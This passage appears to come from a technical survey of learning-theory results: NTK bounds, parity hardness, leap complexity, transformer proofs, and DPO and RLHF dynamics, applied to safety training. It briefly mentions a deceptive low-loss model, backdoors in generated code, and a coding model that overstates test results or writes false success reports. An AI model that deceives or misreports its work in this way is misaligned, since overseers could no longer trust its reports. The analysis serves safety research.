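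There are guarantees for networks that do learn features, but they require more assumptions about the data. *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning* (Shi, Wei and Liang, 2023) compares a trained two-layer network with the best one that uses the features appearing in the trained network's early gradients. In the simplest version, the first layer takes one gradient step and is then frozen, which leaves a convex problem. After $T$ steps on $n$ examples, the expected loss on new data is within terms of order $1/T$ and $1/\sqrt n$ of the loss of the best classifier on those features. That classifier's loss must still be shown to be low, separately for each kind of data. The paper does this for cases such as parity functions and mixtures of Gaussians.

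### Classification with a margin

Developers rarely train classifiers with squared loss. The usual choice for labels $y=\pm1$ is the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-yf(x)})$, which approaches zero only as the outputs grow without limit. Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar (2025), in *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods*, replace the condition on $\lambda$ with a margin. They assume that some unit vector $v$ satisfies

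$$y_i\,\nabla f_{\theta_0}(x_i)\cdot v\ge\gamma$$

for every training example, where $\gamma>0$ is the NTK margin. Moving the parameters a distance $\rho$ along $v$ then raises $y_if(x_i)$ by about $\rho\gamma$ on all the examples at once. A loss of $1/T$ needs $y_if(x_i)$ to be about $\log T$, so a good solution lies at a distance of about $(\log T)/\gamma$ from the start, plus a term for the initial outputs.

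For a network with $h$ hidden layers and smooth activations, trained in small steps from Gaussian starting weights, the following bounds hold up to logarithmic factors in the two losses.

| Quantity | Bound |
|---|---|
| Width needed | a power of $\log n$, times a constant for the depth, divided by $\gamma^{6h+4}$ |
| Training loss after $T$ steps | $\dfrac{1}{\gamma^2T}$ |
| Expected test loss | $\dfrac{e^{O(h)}}{\gamma^2n}+\dfrac{1}{\gamma^2T}$ |

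The required width grows very slowly with the number of examples, a large improvement on $n^6$, but it grows much faster as the margin $\gamma$ shrinks. With two hidden layers, $\gamma=0.1$, an initial output of zero and a step size of 0.5, ten million steps bring the bound on the training loss to about 0.02. The explicit width condition, $m\ge4\beta_h^2(6\rho)^{6h+4}$, then requires about $2\times10^{48}$ units per layer, times the unspecified depth constant $\beta_h^2$. Halving the margin would multiply the required width by 65,536.

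Taheri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can, in general, verify the width condition. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 500 units on 12,000 images of clothing, and a bound computed from the training losses closely followed the measured gap between test and training loss. They present this result only as an indication of how the bound behaves, because the network may not meet the theorem's conditions.

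A second result from the same paper shows how much less efficient training is in the kernel regime. The task is to predict the product of two particular coordinates of a $d$-dimensional string of $\pm1$s. Kernel proofs need about $d^2$ steps and $d^2$ examples. A network of constant width needs about $\log d$ steps and, up to logarithmic factors, $d$ examples when the step size is as large as the width, so that the weights move far from their starting point. This proof relies on a quadratic activation and uniformly random inputs.

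### Which of the many solutions training finds

If one linear classifier separates the training data, infinitely many do. In 2018 Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss converges in direction to the classifier with the largest margin. This tendency, which no term in the loss specifies, is called implicit bias.

For a linear classifier with weights $w$, the update direction is

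$$-\nabla L(w)=\sum_i\frac{y_ix_i}{1+e^{\,y_iw\cdot x_i}}.$$

An example with a score $y_iw\cdot x_i$ of 10 therefore has about 22,000 times as much influence as one with a score of 20. As $w$ grows, only the examples closest to the boundary matter, and the updates keep turning $w$ towards the direction that maximises their distance from it. After $t$ steps, the error in direction shrinks only like $1/\log t$, so halving it can mean going from a thousand steps to a million.

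For deep networks, the known results are weaker. In 2019, Lyu and Li studied networks where multiplying all the parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. They showed that the direction of the parameters tends toward a stationary point of the margin problem, which may not give the largest margin. Transformers don't satisfy the scaling condition, because larger parameters also sharpen their attention. Shi and colleagues object that such analyses start from weights that already classify every training example correctly, whereas networks learn their features earlier.

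The choice of optimiser also affects which classifier training produces. Adam, which together with its variant AdamW has long been the standard choice for language models, divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the gradient's recent typical size. Suppose the training set is the single example $x=(3,1)$ with label $+1$, and the weights start at zero. Every gradient is a multiple of $(3,1)$, so gradient descent moves in that direction. Adam's division makes the steps in the two weights equal (ignoring the small constant that prevents division by zero), so it moves along $(1,1)$. Both drive the training loss to zero, but on the new input $(1,-2)$ the classifier trained by gradient descent outputs $+1$ and the one trained by Adam outputs $-1$. Muon, a newer optimiser, rescales the update to each weight matrix so that it is about equally strong in every direction. Soudry's theorem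 covers neither Adam nor Muon.

### Proofs for transformers

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the most general recent proof for transformers in *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models*. The transformer learns to imitate a "teacher" that averages the input tokens at $K$ chosen positions, then applies a matrix and, optionally, a ReLU. Such teachers include convolution layers with average pooling and some graph networks. After $T$ steps of gradient descent, the loss exceeds its lowest possible value by order $1/T$, and a matching lower bound shows that the excess shrinks no faster. Reducing the excess tenfold therefore takes ten times as many steps, whereas in the kernel regime it takes only a fixed additional time. If the teacher ignores some positions, the transformer cannot copy it perfectly at any finite $\theta$, because softmax attention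 gives every position some weight.

The transformer has one layer, and its attention depends only on the positions of tokens, not their content. The inputs are independent Gaussian vectors, and gradient descent uses the exact average loss over the whole distribution, as if it had infinitely many examples. For the coding model, this would be like learning to read test results from a log where they always appear on lines 7, 12 and 30. In real logs, a failure can appear on any line, so attention has to depend on content.

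Zhang and colleagues also trained transformers on synthetic and real data that didn't match the assumptions exactly, and saw the loss and parameters converge as predicted. Other proofs they review are similarly narrow. Frei and Vardi (2025) study linear classification from examples in the prompt, with linear attention and data from a mixture of Gaussians. Wang and colleagues (2024) allow the relevant positions to change between inputs, but each input specifies which positions are relevant.

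### Avoiding dangerous parameters during training

A run that ends well may still pass through dangerous parameters on the way, which matters if developers stop early or use an intermediate version. Oberman (2026), in *Avoiding Unsafe Sets When Training with Langevin Dynamics*, bounds the probability that this happens at a given time. He models training as gradient descent with constant random noise,

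$$d\theta_t=-\nabla L(\theta_t)\,dt+s\,dW_t,$$

where $W_t$ is Brownian motion and $s$ sets the strength of the noise. The failure region $A$ is a set of parameters that give unacceptable behaviour, such as hidden backdoors in generated code. The bound has four requirements.

- The loss is smooth and strongly convex, so its curvature in every direction lies between two positive constants. Call the lower one $\mu$.
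- The parameters with the lowest loss are outside $A$.
- Everything in $A$ has a loss at least a fixed amount above the minimum.
- The distribution of starting parameters is at a finite distance, in a measure called $\chi^2$, from the distribution that training eventually reaches.

If $p$ is the probability of $A$ under this final distribution, then at every time $t$

$$P(\theta_t\in A)\le p+\sqrt{\chi^2p}\;e^{-\mu t}.$$

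The second term falls to $p$ after a burn-in of $\log(\chi^2/p)/2\mu$, and from then on the probability is at most $2p$. Since $\log\chi^2$ and $\log(1/p)$ can both grow in proportion to the number of parameters $d$, so can the burn-in.

During the burn-in, the probability of being in the failure region can be far above $p$. Oberman gives an example with one parameter, the loss $\theta^2/2$ and a failure region from 4 to 6. The final probability of being in that region is about $3\times10^{-5}$. But a run that starts at 10 has to cross the region on its way to zero, and at time $\log 2$ it has a 75% probability of being inside.

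Oberman also argues that, with enough noise, $p$ is exponentially small in $d$, but the constant in front of the exponential can grow with $d$ and cancel it. For example, if the loss is $\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2$ and $s^2=2$, each parameter in the final distribution is an independent standard normal variable. If $A$ contains every $\theta$ whose first parameter exceeds 3, the minimum is safe and every point in $A$ has a loss of at least 4.5, yet $p$ is 0.135% however many parameters the model has. This contradicts Oberman's claim that the constant stays fixed for regions defined by a few coordinates.

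The loss is not strongly convex even for the model $f(x)=abx$. Oberman treats strong convexity as an idealisation of fine-tuning within one basin of the loss, and shows that a weaker condition is enough for the guarantee. Under the weaker condition, the guaranteed convergence rate can be tiny, because a non-convex bump of height $10s^2$ in the loss may reduce it by a factor of $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million.

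The requirement that unsafe parameters have a higher loss is the most restrictive for safety. Oberman says that this argument does not cover a deceptive model with a low loss, and the safety case that motivated his paper relies on a separate guardrail for such models. If raters reward false reports of success, the parameters with the lowest loss are in $A$.

### How language-model training differs

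No large language model is trained under the conditions of any of these theorems.

| | What the theorems assume | A typical language model |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | No conflicting labels, or a positive margin | The same text can continue in many ways |
| Width | $10^{22}$ units or more in the examples above | Thousands or tens of thousands |
| Features | Fixed at the start, or known to suit the data | Learned during pretraining |
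| Architecture | Fully connected, or one simplified attention layer | Many layers, with attention that depends on content |
| Optimiser | Usually plain gradient descent with small steps | Adam, AdamW or Muon, with changing step sizes |
| Data | A fixed sample, or the whole distribution | Fixed in SFT and DPO; in policy gradient methods it changes with the model |

The first row alone rules out an exact fit in pretraining. If two documents are identical up to "The tests", but one continues with "passed" and the other with "failed", no model can give both continuations a probability of one.

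A short fine-tuning run comes closer to meeting the theory's assumptions. The derivation of $L(t)\le e^{-2\lambda t}L(0)$ requires only that $K$, computed at the base model, has a positive $\lambda$ and hardly changes during the run. The starting weights don't have to be random, and the network doesn't need a particular width. Pretraining shapes $K$, so it can help or hurt. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) finds that when a two-layer linear network learns features very strongly on a first task, this undermines later fine-tuning of the last layer. The features then respond to only one direction of the input, so the last layer's kernel has $\lambda=0$ when there are two or more fine-tuning examples.

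## Functions a network can represent but gradient descent does not find

A very wide network can fit any consistent labels on its training set, but it may do so by memorising them and then do no better than guessing on new inputs. Gradient descent produces this result for some functions that a modest network can represent and another algorithm can learn from about a hundred examples. It fails on these functions because the gradient contains almost no information about which one is correct.

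### Learning from noisy averages

In the statistical query model, a learner receives estimates of averages over the data and never sees individual examples. *Statistical-Query Lower Bounds via Functional Gradients* (Goel, Gollakota and Klivans, 2020) uses a definition in which the learner chooses a function $\phi(x,y)$ with values between −1 and 1, and an oracle returns some number within a tolerance $\tau$ of the average of $\phi$ over the data. Averaging over about $1/\tau^2$ real examples is enough to answer one query, so a tolerance of 0.001 corresponds to about a million examples.

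Gradient descent on large batches is close to this model. For the squared loss $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[(f_\theta(x)-y)^2]$, the gradient is

$$\nabla L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[f_\theta(x)\nabla f_\theta(x)]-\mathbb{E}[y\,\nabla f_\theta(x)].$$

Only the second term depends on the labels, and each of its entries is the average product of the label and a function the network computes. If these averages are close to zero for every candidate target, the update is nearly the same whichever target is correct. With exact averages and unlimited precision, even a tiny difference would add up over time. In practice, a batch of $m$ examples has a sampling error of about $1/\sqrt m$, and rounding adds further error.

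### Parity with a hidden subset

The standard example is parity, this time as a learning problem. The input has 100 bits, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the label is the product of ten of them. The learner doesn't know which ten, and there are about $1.7\times10^{13}$ possible subsets. A learner that knew only nine of the ten positions would still predict no better than chance, because the tenth bit reverses the answer half the time.

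Write $\chi_S(x)$ for the product of the bits in subset $S$. The product of two different parities is itself a product of some of the bits, so its average is zero and the two are uncorrelated. It follows that, for any function $g$ with $\mathbb{E}[g^2]\le1$,

$$\sum_S\mathbb{E}[g(x)\chi_S(x)]^2\le1.$$

The average squared correlation over all the subsets is therefore at most one in $1.7\times10^{13}$, so a typical correlation is about $2.4\times10^{-7}$. The sampling error of a million-example batch is 0.001, about 4,000 times as large. Measuring a correlation that small would take about $1.7\times10^{13}$ examples.

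Other methods solve the problem easily. Each example rules out about half of the wrong subsets, so 60 examples almost certainly leave only the right one. If we write the bits as 0s and 1s, each example becomes a linear equation modulo 2 in 100 unknowns, and Gaussian elimination can solve the system with slightly more than 100 correctly labelled examples.

The same inequality shows that at most a million subsets can have a correlation of 0.001 or more with any one query. A learner with that tolerance may therefore need about 17 million queries. Needing that many queries doesn't rule out success by itself, because a network with a billion parameters gets a billion averages in every step. A stronger argument has to be based on the size of the gradients relative to the noise.

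### Cross-predictability

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, give such an argument for any distribution of targets. They draw two targets $F$ and $F'$ independently and define the cross-predictability as

$$\mathrm{CP}=\mathbb{E}_{F,F'}\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[F(x)F'(x)\big]\Big)^2.$$

CP is 1 if the input is always the same, and $2^{-n}$ for completely random functions of $n$ random bits. For the parities of ten bits out of 100, the inner average is 1 if the two subsets are the same and 0 otherwise, so CP is $1/(1.7\times10^{13})$.

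Their bound covers gradient descent with batches of $m$ examples and random noise of size $\sigma$ in each update. Whatever the network and its starting parameters, the error rate on new inputs is at least

$$\frac12-\frac{J}{\sigma}\Big(\frac1m+\mathrm{CP}\Big)^{1/4}.$$

The quantity $J$, which Abbe and Sandon call the junk flow, is the sum of the sizes of the steps that the same procedure would take on randomly labelled data. With ten hidden bits and unlimited batches, the last factor is about 0.0005, so accuracy stays within one percentage point of 50% if $J$ is at most 20 times $\sigma$. With fifty hidden bits, the factor is about $6\times10^{-8}$, and accuracy stays within that range if $J$ is at most about 180,000 times $\sigma$.

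Large-batch gradient descent can learn random parities of $k$ bits only if $k$ stays constant as $n$ grows, assuming the network size, the number of steps and $1/\sigma$ grow at most polynomially in $n$. The bound holds for any starting parameters that don't depend on the hidden subset. It also holds for a particular subset when the starting weights are independent and random, because such a network treats all input positions alike.

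### Why small batches change the theorem

The bound adds $1/m$ to the cross-predictability (CP), where $m$ is the batch size. With a million examples per batch, the last factor is therefore at least about 0.03 however small CP is, and with one example per batch the bound rules nothing out. This limitation doesn't come from a weak proof, because Abbe and Sandon also show that SGD with a batch size of one can learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parity, as long as noise and rounding errors are small enough. Abbe, Kamath, Malach, Sandon and Srebro published a further result of this kind in 2021.

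A gradient computed from one example can contain all the information in that example, but averaging over many examples obscures the individual ones. Abbe and Sandon construct a network whose starting parameters make SGD updates carry out the steps of whatever learning algorithm the designer has chosen, which for parity could be Gaussian elimination. The starting parameters don't depend on the hidden subset, but they do depend on the algorithm, so the designer has to know the algorithm and build it in.

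An ordinary network starts with random or pretrained weights, and nothing in the construction suggests that either would contain such machinery. Still, the result rules out any blanket claim that SGD can't learn parity, so an impossibility theorem about small batches has to assume something about the network or its starting parameters.

### Leap complexity

Some functions of several hidden bits are much easier to learn than parity because the network can find the bits one at a time. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this with a number called the leap. The target is a sum of products of bits, and the products can be added in any order. The leap is the largest number of new bits added in any one step, under the order that makes this number smallest. The sum $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ has leap 1 because each product adds one new bit, while the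 single product $x_1x_2x_3$ has leap 3 because it adds all three bits at once.

The gradient of a single hidden unit $\sigma(w\cdot x)$ shows why this matters, where $\sigma$ is now the unit's activation function. The part of its gradient that involves the label $y$ and the weight $w_2$ is proportional to $\mathbb{E}[y\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)\,x_2]$. Let all the weights be zero except $w_1$. For the sum, this average equals

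$$\mathbb{E}[x_1\sigma'(w_1x_1)]=\tfrac12\big(\sigma'(w_1)-\sigma'(-w_1)\big),$$

which for a ReLU unit with positive $w_1$ is one half. The term $x_1$ gives the network a direct reason to increase $w_1$, and a nonzero $w_1$ then produces a signal for $w_2$. For the single product the average is zero, since $w_2$ gets a signal only once both $w_1$ and $w_3$ differ from zero. With small random weights of size $1/\sqrt d$ on $d$ input bits, that signal is of order $w_1w_3$, or $1/d$.

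Abbe and colleagues conjecture that SGD with a fresh example at each step needs about $d^{\max(L-1,\,1)}$ steps to learn a target with leap $L$. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Target | Leap | Order of steps | $d=100$ | $d=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ | 1 | $d$ | $10^2$ | $10^4$ |
| $x_1x_2x_3$ | 3 | $d^2$ | $10^4$ | $10^8$ |
| $x_1x_2x_3+x_1x_2\cdots x_6$ | 3 | $d^2$ | $10^4$ | $10^8$ |
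| $x_1x_2\cdots x_6$ | 6 | $d^5$ | $10^{10}$ | $10^{20}$ |
| $x_1x_2\cdots x_{10}$ | 10 | $d^9$ | $10^{18}$ | $10^{36}$ |

Intermediate terms don't help a method with a fixed kernel, because the number of examples it needs depends only on the target's degree. It needs on the order of $d^3$ examples to learn the first target in the table.

The conjecture concerns fully connected networks whose initial weights have no preferred direction, which excludes networks built to imitate another algorithm. It also allows for exceptional coefficients that make a target harder to learn than its leap suggests. The proof covers only some functions of Gaussian inputs, learned by two-layer networks with smooth activations using a modified SGD that trains one layer at a time and projects its steps. A matching lower bound holds for learners that can query only averages of the label times some function.

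The leap doesn't limit every gradient method. *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (Dandi, Pesce and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which simple changes to SGD, such as evaluating the gradient at a slightly shifted point, reduced the number of examples needed to the general statistical query bound. These changes don't help with parity when labels are $\pm1$, because any query then splits into a part without the label and a part multiplied by it.

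Abbe and colleagues also trained a network with 300 hidden units on a target made of four products, of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits, for $d=100$. The network learned them in that order, after roughly $d$, $d^3$, $d^3$ and $d^4$ steps, and the test error hardly moved in between. The last plateau lasted on the order of 100 million steps. A developer who watched only the loss would probably decide well before it ended that training had converged. Such a plateau would also look like the diminishing returns that the debate safety case relies on.

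### Sensitivity and randomly initialised transformers

Transformers also fail to learn the parity of all the bits, even though it has no hidden subset and the argument from many candidates therefore doesn't directly apply. One explanation is based on sensitivity, the number of single-bit flips that change a function's output on a given input. For parity, this is always the full input length $N$. Hahn and Rofin showed in 2024 that a transformer can compute such sensitive functions only at sharp, isolated minima of the loss, where a small change in the parameters ruins the result.

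*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) examines how much of the parameter space computes a given function. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues prove that if the parameters of a transformer with width $D$ and $L$ layers are drawn at random from a bounded set, then with probability 1, at least $N^{(D-1)/2L-5}$ strings of length $N$ have sensitivity zero once $N$ is large enough. For a width of 129 and four layers, this is at least $N^{11}$ strings. Neither parity nor the parity of a fixed subset has any such strings at any length. The set of parameters that compute either function at every length, with outputs a fixed margin from the decision threshold, therefore has zero volume.

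Kövér and colleagues call these functions provably unlearnable, but the theorem doesn't show this, because it describes only random parameters before training and not gradient descent. In the toy network $f(x)=abx$, the solutions $ab=1$ form a curve with zero area, yet gradient descent gets arbitrarily close to it.

The theorem also applies to FIRST, the function that returns the first bit. In experiments by Kövér and colleagues, transformers trained on 10,000 strings of 100 bits learned FIRST and majority perfectly, while those trained on parity didn't come close to parity's sensitivity. They explain the success on FIRST by noting that the theorem covers only sufficiently long inputs, but they don't say how long. Another assumption widens the gap between the theorem and practice. Transformers normalise their activations by dividing by a standard deviation, and in practice they include a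 small constant to avoid division by zero. The main theorem sets this constant to zero. Kövér and colleagues prove that with a positive constant, no transformer computes any non-constant function at every length with a fixed margin, which would rule out majority too.

The measurements of untrained networks are more useful for ordinary input lengths. Across four ways of drawing the starting weights and a range of sizes, nearly all of the sampled 100-bit strings had sensitivities at or near zero. This agrees with a conjecture by Abbe and Sandon that training fails when a target's average squared correlation with a randomly initialised network shrinks faster than any inverse power of the input length.

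### What small transformers learned in tests

Altabaa and colleagues compare theory and practice most directly. They trained four-layer transformers of width 256 on inputs of 8 to 256 symbols, with training sets of 256 to 65,536 examples and five random seeds per setting. Every run had the same number of optimiser steps. They counted a task as solved at a given length if at least one run scored 90% or more, on a scale where chance is 0%.

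The failure to fit parity in training, mentioned earlier, occurred even with eight-bit strings. With 65,536 training examples, accuracy on the training data was between 49.7% and 59.1%. There are only 256 eight-bit strings, so the network failed to learn their parities even though the training data repeated them many times.

Parity of a hidden subset was easier at short lengths, but at each length from 64 bits up, at most one of the 25 runs succeeded. This is roughly what the conjecture about the leap would predict, although it isn't about transformers. With three hidden bits, for example, going from 8 to 64 input bits would multiply the required steps by 64, but the number of steps was fixed. Transformers didn't have this difficulty when the label was whether all the bits in a hidden subset were 1.

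The sensitivity theory applies to nine of the 19 tasks and was right about six. The three it got wrong, including binary addition, are tasks it doesn't class as hard but the transformers failed to learn at longer lengths. Transformers therefore seem likely to fail on tasks with high sensitivity, but low sensitivity seems to be only weak evidence that they will succeed.

### Intermediate targets, easier examples and written steps

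The table of leaps shows one remedy, which is to add the product of the first three bits to a target of six bits. This reduces the predicted number of steps from $d^5$ to $d^2$. Altabaa and colleagues saw a similar effect with Edge Existence, a task in which the model decides whether a graph contains a given edge. Small transformers failed to learn the task from the final answer alone but learned it when the training signal covered every edge.

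Some targets contain their own intermediate steps. Dandi and colleagues study targets in which $d$ inputs combine into $d^\varepsilon$ hidden quantities, with $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, and these combine into one number that determines the label. They prove that a three-layer network, trained one layer at a time, learns the hidden quantities from about $d^{1+\varepsilon}$ examples and their combination from about $d^{k\varepsilon}$, where $k$ is the degree of the polynomial involved. For $d=1{,}000$, $\varepsilon=1/2$ and $k=3$, each step needs about 32,000 examples. A kernel method needs about a million for the simplest part of the same target. The network can learn the hidden quantities without labels for them, but the target's labels must correlate with them.

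Starting with easier examples can create a signal that uniform data lack. In the parity problem with ten hidden bits, suppose each bit in the first examples is $+1$ with probability 95%, so that its mean is 0.9. The average of $y\,(x_i-0.9)$ is then $0.9^9-0.9^{11}\approx0.07$ for each of the ten relevant bits and zero for the other 90, and a few thousand examples are enough to distinguish the two groups. Once the network relies on the right ten bits, training can switch to uniform strings, where the network only has to fit a function with 1,024 cases.

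Written reasoning can split parity into small steps. If each demonstration writes out the running product after every relevant bit, the model only has to learn to multiply the last result by one more bit. This product of two inputs has leap 2, so learning it is predicted to take on the order of $d$ training steps instead of $d^9$. Altabaa and colleagues found that none of five pretrained models solved parity for 128 bits without reasoning. With reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved most task settings at that length, and parity is not among the exceptions they list. This shows that written steps can get around the barrier in a model that can already use them. It does not show whether reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer would discover such steps, since the model must first produce them by chance.

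### Which safety behaviours might be hard in this way

These theorems and experiments concern artificial functions, bit strings and small graphs, so applying them to safety behaviours is a matter of inference.

A rule with many conditions is not necessarily hard. Suppose the coding model must ask for human approval exactly when ten conditions all hold, and write each condition as $x_i=\pm1$. The rule is

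$$\prod_{i=1}^{10}\frac{1+x_i}{2},$$

which expands into every possible product of the conditions, each with coefficient $1/1024$. The single conditions are among these terms, so the leap is 1. In random sessions the signal for each condition is weak, but it is still about 4,000 times the typical correlation in the parity example. If the developer arranges for approval to be necessary in half of the training sessions, each condition's average product with a $\pm1$ label rises to about 0.5. Rules with exceptions, such as refusing unless the user is a verified researcher whose account has no flag, also leave a signal on each condition.

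A rule is hard for gradient descent to learn only if its conditions are uninformative on their own. Suppose an operator controls a coding model's permission to edit live systems with a command that reverses the current setting. The model's current permission then depends on whether the log contains an odd or even number of these commands. If the demonstrations show only the final decision, the model has to learn parity. A log that records "on" or "off" each time avoids the problem, because only the latest entry matters.

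Few rules that developers want are likely to resemble random parities. Two sensible policies on dangerous requests will agree about most requests, so the cross-predictability of such policies is probably high. A pretrained model also has features that correspond to many human concepts, whereas the theorems assume a target chosen independently of the network. If a rule does have a large leap, the developer might see no gradual improvement during training and be unable to tell whether the rule is out of reach or needs more steps. The developer could supply the missing intermediate targets by having the model write down whether each of the rule's conditions holds before it decides. This requires labels for every condition, so someone has to know what the conditions are.

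## How separable good and bad responses must be in preference training

A language model converts text into a list of numbers called a hidden state, and its last layer of weights turns that list into a probability for each possible next token. Suppose the coding model's hidden states form two clusters, one for sessions with failed tests and one for sessions without. The centres are a distance $d$ apart, and along the line between them each cluster has a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. A boundary halfway between the centres misclassifies a session with probability $\Phi(-d/2s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 2.3% when $d=4s$ and 31% when $d=s$. If the clusters are equally common and have the same spread in every direction, no boundary does better, so training only the last layer cannot reduce this error.

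### Distinguishability and the speed of DPO

*Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (Im and Li, 2024) builds a theory of DPO on this picture. The model is given a statement and answers whether it would say such a thing. For each behaviour, DPO trains the model to prefer "Yes" to "No" for statements that fit the behaviour and "No" to "Yes" for statements that contradict it. In the theory, only the last layer changes, so the hidden states stay fixed. The hidden states for the two kinds of statement are drawn independently from two distributions with means $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$. The clusters therefore consist of prompts, not responses, and the distance $d=\|\mu_+-\mu_-\|$ measures how distinguishable the behaviour is.

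DPO then amounts to logistic regression. Let $w$ be the last layer's weights for "Yes" minus its weights for "No", and $w_0$ its starting value. For a statement with hidden state $h$ and label $y=\pm1$, the loss is

$$\log\!\big(1+e^{-\beta y\,(w-w_0)\cdot h}\big).$$

This is convex, and if some direction separates the statements, long training approaches the largest-margin direction, as for any linear classifier. Im and Li study the early steps instead. At the start all examples have equal weight, so the first update points along the difference between the two sample means and its length is proportional to that difference. For the last layer's weights $W$ after $t$ steps of size $\eta$, they prove that

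$$\|W_t-W_0\|\le 6\beta\eta\,t\,d$$

with high probability, provided that the step size is small and the hidden states are not too long or too spread out. Because this is an upper bound, it shows that a behaviour with small $d$ moves the weights slowly, but not that one with large $d$ moves them quickly.

Two further theorems concern accuracy and require more compact clusters. Under the first, the cosine of the angle between the model's $w$ and the ideal direction $\mu_+-\mu_-$ rises at a rate of at least a constant times $d$ for a number of steps proportional to $1/d$. Under the second, the model classifies at least $p$% of the examples correctly by the end of those steps, if the ideal direction separates $p$% of them with a large enough margin.

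The constants in these theorems are severe. Inserting the largest allowed number of steps shows that the guaranteed rise in the cosine is never more than

$$\tfrac13\,u\,(1-13u-\varphi),$$

where $\varphi$ is the cosine at the start and $u$ is a number that is smaller for more compact clusters. If $w$ starts at right angles to the ideal direction, this is at most $1/156$, so the theorem guarantees a turn from 90° to 89.6° at best. The margin in the accuracy theorem must be more than twice the bound that the theorem places on the typical length of a hidden state. If margin means the ordinary distance to the boundary, hardly any example can satisfy this, because the boundary passes through the origin and no hidden state is farther from it than its own length. The theory therefore explains why some behaviours are faster to learn but says little about how accurate a real model will be.

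Im and Li tested the prediction about speed on Llama-2-7B with five behaviours, each with 500 statements for and 500 against. The behaviours ranged from subscribing to average utilitarianism, the least distinguishable, to subscribing to Buddhism, the most. The loss fell faster for the more distinguishable behaviours, whether they trained only the last layer or all the parameters. They saw a similar pattern with Mistral-7B. Five behaviours is a small sample, and they differ in subject as well as in $d$.

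When a developer trains several behaviours together, the first update follows the average of their mean differences. Suppose two behaviours have perpendicular mean differences of lengths 4 and 1. The average improvement for each is proportional to its squared length, so the first step improves the more distinguishable behaviour 16 times as much. Im and Li trained pairs of behaviours together and found larger gaps between the loss curves for pairs with larger gaps in predicted improvement. A developer might therefore see the total loss fall because the model has learned to avoid insults, even though it has learned little about how to avoid overstating test results.

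Separation also makes it easier to train the model in the opposite direction. After DPO, the two kinds of statement were farther apart relative to their spread. Im and Li then reversed the labels and trained again, and the loss fell much faster for the DPO-trained model than for the base model. On a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, the early steps of reversed training undid most of the original training.

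### Guarantees for many values and for the best response

Im and Li also proved a bound on new inputs. In *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (Im and Li, 2024), the data contain $K$ values, each with one cluster of statements for it and one against, and DPO trains on $Q$ examples from each cluster. The share of new examples that the model ranks wrongly is at most

$$2KQ^2e^{-Q/45}.$$

For ten values, this falls below 5% at about 880 examples per cluster, and for a thousand values at about 1,110. The required number grows only with $\log K$, so multiplying the number of values by a hundred requires about a quarter more examples per cluster.

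The assumptions are much stronger than in the example with $d=4s$. Each pair of centres is a distance of 2 apart, the directions that represent different values are perpendicular, and the spread is at most $1/(32\sqrt Q)$. With $Q=880$ examples, the centres are then at least 1,900 standard deviations apart. The bound holds only with a stated probability, and in the simplified version of the theorem the expression for that probability is negative until $Q$ reaches roughly 160,000. Im and Li found that the directions in real hidden states were close to perpendicular after they subtracted a component common to all behaviours, which supports the assumption about directions but not the one about spread.

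*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) analyses only how quickly training identifies the best response in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF fits a reward model to raters' comparisons, then trains the language model to score highly on it, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Kang's theorem for a fixed set of comparisons has three main conditions.

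- The true reward is among the candidates that the learner considers.
- The set of candidates is compact, which here means that a finite number of them can approximate all the others to any chosen accuracy.
- Under every candidate, the best response to each prompt beats all the others by at least some fixed margin.

The expected loss from choosing the response with the highest learned reward then shrinks like $e^{-cn}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. Earlier bounds on the error in recovering the whole trained model shrink only like $1/n$.

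The exponential rate can still be slow. For pairwise comparisons, $c=\gamma^2/[128(\log2+2B)^2]$, where $B$ bounds the size of the rewards, and any reward that picks wrong responses must fit the raters' preferences worse by at least $\gamma$. With $B=1$ and $\gamma=0.01$, it takes about nine million comparisons to reduce the bound by a factor of $e$.

The condition on the margin is a bigger problem, because it rules out ordinary neural reward models. If every candidate reward model must score its best response above the others by a fixed margin, a small enough change to the reward cannot change which response is best. When parameters vary continuously over a bounded range, a series of such small changes can turn any candidate into any other. All the candidates must then have the same best response to practically every prompt, which leaves nothing to learn. Kang's simulation does not meet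 the condition either, as he acknowledges, because its 25-parameter class includes a reward of zero for every response. Exponential decay still fitted the simulated errors better than $1/n$ did.

Kang's result also does not establish how often the trained model writes the best response. The reward model could rank an honest report first for every session, and the language model could still write a false report in 30% of sessions because it samples its reports.

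### When DPO and RLHF share a wrong answer

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, question the standard claim that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum. Let $\delta$ be the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the other, so that a positive $\delta$ means the model favours the preferred one. If the true reward difference between the two is $\Delta r$, the RLHF optimum has

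$$\delta^*=\delta_{\text{ref}}+\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}.$$

The optimum gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one only if $\delta_{\text{ref}}>-\Delta r/\beta$. Yang and colleagues claim that the two methods are equivalent exactly when this inequality holds for every pair in the data, and that otherwise they optimise fundamentally different objectives.

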